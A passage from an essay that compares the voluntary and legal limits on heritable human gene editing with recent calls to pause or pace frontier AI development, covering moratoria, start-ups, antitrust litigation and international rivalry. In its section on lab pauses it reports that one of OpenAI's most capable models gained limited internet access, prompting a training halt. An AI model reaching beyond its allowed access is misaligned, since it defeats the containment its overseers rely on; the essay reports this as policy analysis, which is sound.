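He Jiankui's experiment is a better argument against repeating the Napa request than against the Nature proposal. He Jiankui had ignored a request from other scientists, whereas the 2019 group was appealing to governments, which can pass laws and punish people. Doudna could answer that a declaration without penalties would not have stopped him either. But enforceable rules take years to negotiate, and a declaration might have been useful in the meantime. The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested, since they agreed about clinical use and both wanted governments involved.

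The WHO did some of what each side wanted. In July 2019 it asked countries to suspend clinical germline experiments, and in August it announced the first steps towards a registry of future studies. Doudna welcomed both because they made it hard for anyone to claim ignorance of the rules.

### From the London summit to the start-ups

The third summit met in London in March 2023. Its organising committee, led by Robin Lovell-Badge, a British developmental biologist, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The committee found that the necessary safety standards and governance systems were not in place, and that public debate was still important in deciding whether to use the technology. This position was closer to the caution of 2015 than to the talk of a pathway in 2018.

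Two years later, in May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies went further and jointly called for a ten-year global halt to germline editing (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of the societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of cases where editing would be useful as other therapies improve, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. BioNews points out in *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* that the call has no legal force. Lanphier chaired the Alliance in 2015, and its members still have somatic treatments to protect from a backlash.

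They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), this time in response to companies that wanted to normalize embryo editing. Smith and Hunt made the case again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026).

Cathy Tie's company Manhattan Genomics, originally called Manhattan Project, was the first to announce publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported in September that Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York. Origin has promised to work only in the United States and to obey federal rules. But the Center for Genetics and Society,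 which campaigns against germline editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to get around federal limits through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments.

Other companies have looked abroad. Preventive, which says it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be safe, has explored working in the United Arab Emirates. A reporter told KQED that embryo editing is legal there. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream estimated that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. The organisations behind the ten-year call think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Both estimates could be right, because a team could implant edited embryos long before anyone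 knows whether the editing is safe.

The technology has improved. Reason's *New embryo editing technique takes us a step closer to designing babies* (2026) describes a June preprint in which Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried base editing in human embryos. Base editing changes single DNA letters without cutting through both strands. When Egli used ordinary CRISPR on embryos in 2020, they repaired the cut properly only about half the time, and otherwise lost long stretches of DNA or even a whole chromosome. Base editing avoided that damage, but many of the embryos were still mosaics. That is a serious obstacle for a clinic, which can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, because those cells may carry the right edit while others do not. Egli said that nobody was proposing to use the method in clinics tomorrow.

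Doudna took a similar view in April 2026. She told Noema that there could be an argument for correcting a gene once, so that a family would not have to select embryos in every generation. But she said "we are not there yet" because scientists do not understand well enough how editing works in embryos. She also asked for a framework that scientists would respect and a culture of responsible use. Her request was milder than the enforceable regulation she wanted in 2020, and close to the self-governance she had said failed with He.

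### Why no second case is known

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, writing after the London summit, knew of no further attempt at heritable editing since He's. They were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint", though they would be the natural people to take some credit. They also conceded that nobody can monitor the whole world. The summit organisers learned of He's experiment only after the births, so the lack of known attempts since then is encouraging but not conclusive.

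Law has probably done the most to restrain people who disagree with the consensus. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, wanted to edit embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children. Doudna told Kearney that there was no consensus that this was medically necessary. Rebrikov still planned to do it, but he said publicly that he would wait for regulators' approval before implanting an embryo. American law also seems to restrain the start-ups, since a company would otherwise have little reason to consider the Emirates. About 30 countries, including the United States, had direct or indirect bans by 2019, according to Reints.

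The American ban on pregnancies from edited embryos depends on Congress renewing the Aderholt Amendment, a rider of roughly 100 words that it has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. The rider stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. Doudna told Kearney that a different measure, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, makes germline editing illegal, but that amendment restricts federal money for embryo research. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the Aderholt rider had "held a line". Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the rider.

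In 2015 the National Institutes of Health declared that it would not fund any gene editing in embryos, as *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* records. That policy withholds public money but doesn't stop private investors such as Armstrong, who has since put money into Preventive. It may even leave more of the work to companies, which have less reason to publish their findings.

The effect of norms is harder to see, because a scientist who never considers an experiment leaves no record. A columnist whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2026 had heard from scientists who privately favoured a more relaxed approach but were too timid to say so, which suggests that disapproval still has some effect. But the columnist thought they also had He's fate in mind. Doudna likewise credits the Chinese government's response, which included closing He's laboratory and jailing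 him, with making it clear that others should not follow. It is difficult to tell from outside whether scientists are held back by fear of disapproval or fear of prison. In one case a norm has acquired legal force, because the Broad Institute's written licences for base editing and a related method forbid any human germline use. Nonprofit institutions can still use the tools for internal research without a licence.

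Technical difficulty deters only people who care about the result. He Jiankui went ahead with a method that was plainly not ready, and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge think he showed that heritable editing is relatively easy to do "very badly". A careful doctor, though, may decide that mosaicism is reason enough to wait, even where the law allows heritable editing.

Demand has also been low, because most couples at risk can rely on embryo testing, as Greely pointed out in 2015. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. There are more such couples elsewhere, including perhaps thousands for sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa. Still, most scientists and companies have given up very little by holding back.

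Berry, by contrast, argues that if hardly anyone needs embryo editing to avoid disease, its real use is enhancement. He told the Berkeley meeting that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could make babies smarter, because many genes influence intelligence and their effects depend on one another and on the child's surroundings. But a company can attract customers without a proven product, and parents who believed its promise would be a much larger market than the few couples with no healthy embryos.

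## Whether the gene-editing example carries over to AI

AI researchers cited the limits on gene editing almost as soon as they asked for limits on AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute letter that Bengio signed in March 2023, argues that society has paused dangerous technologies before. A footnote lists human germline modification as an example, along with human cloning, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The germline example was shaky, because He Jiankui had created gene-edited babies more than four years earlier.

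### What the AI statements asked for

The signers of the pause letter wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but no leading lab paused. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced his own AI company that July.

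Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause would have achieved little at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the safety of the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants companies to slow down, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

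On 30 May 2023 Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, joined Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces the statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, which was easy to do because the statement does not commit signatories to any action.

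The closest match to the gene-editing limits came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Hinton and Bengio both signed. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000.

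The 2015 summit committee's two conditions for germline editing, resolved safety questions and "broad societal consensus", were very similar to those in the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. The similarity may be a coincidence, since safety and consent are obvious things to ask for. Neither the committee nor the institute explained how to measure consent. In a poll the institute published with its statement, 64 percent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it was safe, and only 5 percent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, presented the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can want regulation without wanting a ban. Brian Armstrong had overstated the Pew figures on embryo editing in much the same way.

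The 2015 committee restricted one use of gene editing and left laboratory research open, whereas the superintelligence statement forbids making the technology at all. That broader ban fits Hinton and Bengio's fear of a disaster nobody intended. It is also harder to tell when someone is about to cross the line with AI. A doctor knows when he is placing an edited embryo in a womb, but a company may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

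This makes the safety condition harder to meet. Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou tested CRISPR-Cas9 directly in embryos and learned how badly it worked. Researchers who want to know whether superintelligence would be safe have to study weaker systems, and Amodei thinks today's models have become good enough to learn from. It is unclear whether those lessons will hold for much stronger systems. The Guangzhou results are a reason for caution, since the same guide RNA had worked far better in cultured cells than in embryos.

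Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or "even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description is hard to reconcile with the statement's word "prohibition".

### The case for following the biologists

By October 2026, several AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, and the comparison had reached public radio in KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026). The best precedent is probably biologists' voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. It lasted two years, until the National Institutes of Health replaced it with formal guidelines, according to *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024). Scientists who helped write those guidelines regard the approach as a success.

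Baltimore and Lovell-Badge make a more modest claim for the gene-editing statements. When they learned in Hong Kong of He Jiankui's experiment, they could judge it against conditions that had already been published, which helped the organisers respond within days. They recommend that leaders in science propose guiding principles for AI too, but allow that "more stringent governance may be necessary". Their advice concerns AI in research, so it gives little support to the view that principles would be enough for the companies that train frontier models.

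Noema credits the biologists' character, contrasting their humility with the "hyper-scaling accelerationists of AI". It says biologists are humble because they know how little they understand. Craig Venter, who helped to map the human genome, says scientists know less than 1 percent about how all the genes work. But AI researchers do not understand their systems well either. The pause letter said that not even the creators of the latest models could understand or reliably control them, and the companies kept building. Ignorance alone evidently does not make people cautious. Gene editing has also had its own enthusiasts, from He Jiankui to the embryo-editing start-ups, so the difference probably has more to do with what each field stood to lose than with character.

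### What restraint costs

Biologists could give up creating gene-edited babies and still keep most commercial uses of gene editing. British and American regulators approved gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease in late 2023, while the limits on germline editing were still in place.

The backlash that some biologists feared also had a precedent. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doudna recalls that his death made the whole field "go away, mostly, for at least a decade".

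AI companies have no separate business to fall back on. A frontier lab sells the model it has just trained and raises money on the promise of a better one. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion when its chief executive proposed a slowdown.

Supporters of the superintelligence statement suggest that companies instead build controllable tools for health, energy and education, which would be AI's version of somatic treatment. But companies use the same general-purpose models for many kinds of work, so a model that is better at drug research may also be better at hacking. Cas9 also has more than one use, but doctors can treat a patient's blood cells without anyone implanting an edited embryo, whereas improving a general-purpose model brings superintelligence nearer.

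Under what Amodei calls "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believes that if companies slowed down together, none would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage. Companies are more likely to accept a plan like this than a prohibition, but it would also gain less time.

### Who has to hold back

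In 1975 the people who had to hold back were mostly academics, and their funders could set conditions on their work. The guidelines that followed Asilomar applied to institutions that took federal research money. AI companies raise their own money and compete with one another, which creates a collective action problem: all would gain from restraint, but any company that holds back alone loses. In a joint statement in July 2026, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

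OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its work twice that year. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The New York Times' *OpenAI’s Two-Week Pause* (2026) described this as the first known case of a major lab voluntarily slowing down. From 20 September to 1 October, the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new safeguards that followed.

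These pauses show that a company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. But together they lasted less than a month, and OpenAI would have had to repair its containment after the September failure anyway. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for six months over a danger that had not yet appeared.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks one company could do more by itself. It would stop all research that makes its models more capable and move the staff to safety work and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and it would resume the research if no competitor paused too. That condition limits the company's potential losses, but it also requires managers to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals have really paused. Irving admits that companies tend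 not to act on such evidence.

### The antitrust suit

American law has mostly reinforced the gene-editing limits, but it may hinder an agreement on AI. Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

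Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies taking a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They do not object if a company slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, shares the fear that AI could "kill us all" and thinks private deals between powerful companies make that more likely.

The case looks weak if it rests on the public statements, because praising a rival's essay does not amount to agreeing to do anything. But even an unsuccessful suit could make company lawyers nervous about the next joint meeting.

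Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. They have some reason for suspicion, since competitors allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also agree to spend less on improving them. The scientists at Napa had no comparable worry, because no one was selling embryo editing.

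### Whether anyone would notice a violation

Frontier AI development is easier to monitor than gene editing. The summit organisers learned about He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins were born, and the tools he used are cheap. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite an estimate that by 2019 a gene-editing template cost $65 to design with CRISPR, against $1,000 with rival methods. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips and a large power supply, which a company would struggle to hide. The pause letter accordingly called for regulators to track large pools of computing power.

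An observer who finds the building still cannot easily tell from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a more dangerous model. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this, and he wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. Tracking may also become less effective if developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer chips.

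### Rivalry between countries

A country that restricts a technology may lose the work to another country. The political scientists O'Brien-Udry and Pratt measured how far this happened with gene editing. They combined three earlier surveys to score how strict the rules were in each of 39 countries. They tracked more than 100,000 researchers through the affiliations on scientific papers from 2002 to 2021, and counted how many moved between each pair of countries every year. If strict rules drove people away, the effect should have grown after 2012, when CRISPR-Cas9 made the work more valuable.

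The effect of strict rules on researchers' moves grew after 2012, but not by much. Each additional point of strictness, on a scale of just over five points, meant about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moving from one given country to another. For Germany, which has strict rules, the loss adds up to about 31 researchers by 2019. Scientists in an unrelated field showed no similar shift, which makes it more likely that the rules were responsible. Stricter countries also registered fewer clinical trials and patent applications after 2012. Even so, 31 people over eight years is a small loss for a country with as much research as Germany, which suggests that countries can tolerate the losses from strict rules on gene editing.

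O'Brien-Udry and Pratt also ran an experiment with 1,075 Americans in July 2020. All of them read a short description of gene editing. Some, chosen at random, then read an invented news story about scientists who had deleted genes linked to cancer from a group of babies. The story was set in the United States, Britain or China. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with four statements.

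The American story reduced support for public funding, support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments, and confidence in American scientists by about half a point each. The Chinese story also reduced all three, although it had nothing to do with American scientists. For the British story, only the drop in support for funding was clear. The differences between the effects of the foreign and domestic stories were not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. None of the stories increased demand for stricter regulation, perhaps because demand was already high.

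The biologists' fear of a backlash was therefore reasonable, even when the scientist responsible worked abroad. The results also suggest why governments might regulate too little. A permissive country keeps the researchers and investment it attracts, while other countries share the damage from any scandal. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expect similar patterns with other breakthroughs, including AI, but they tested only gene editing.

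Their results may be of little use for understanding the rivalry that matters most in AI. They observe that geopolitical rivalry has not been a serious obstacle to cooperation on gene editing, and no government seems to fear that a rival will become more powerful by producing edited babies. With AI, the fear that a rival will become more powerful is close to the main one. In a second essay, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

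Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. He and Amodei disagree largely because they have different estimates of how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

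### Whether experts should set the question

Critics of the gene-editing example also object that the limits came from meetings of invited experts, as Zwart does about Napa. According to the podcast Distillations, 150 scientists argued for four days at Asilomar in 1975 before agreeing on guidelines for doing recombinant DNA research safely. Alexander Capron, who was there, told Michigan Public (2025) that the meeting was about dangers but the participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". People in that mood are likely to ask how to do the work safely and spend little time on whether to do it.

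In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers and others to the same place. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles they produced cover research, ethics and long-term risks, but nobody had any means of enforcing them. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that, because advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, it should be planned for with matching care. Six years later, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted the second of these and said that such planning was not happening.

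Karpf raises the same objection to Amodei's plan, asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all when the man proposing the rules runs the company winning the race. The superintelligence statement is more open, since it makes public support a condition and its signers include clergy, actors, and politicians from the left and right. But their signing the finished text does not mean they helped decide what it should ask for.

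Experts who raise an alarm often cannot keep the argument to themselves. By 1977, according to the magazine Distillations, legislators wanted to control recombinant DNA research, activists wanted to ban it, and journalists were pressing Paul Berg on ethics. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret the moratorium and called it "a silly emotional response", which is fairly good evidence that the scientists had lost control of the debate. The early American guidelines built on the scientists' moratorium, and other countries followed, so a closed meeting did help lead to public rules.

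Hinton and Bengio took their warnings directly to the public and to governments, so the charge of secrecy is hard to sustain against them. It is stronger against a slowdown that companies design. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and argues that slower progress would leave more time for public debate, but his three steps give roles to companies, evaluators and governments, and none to the public.
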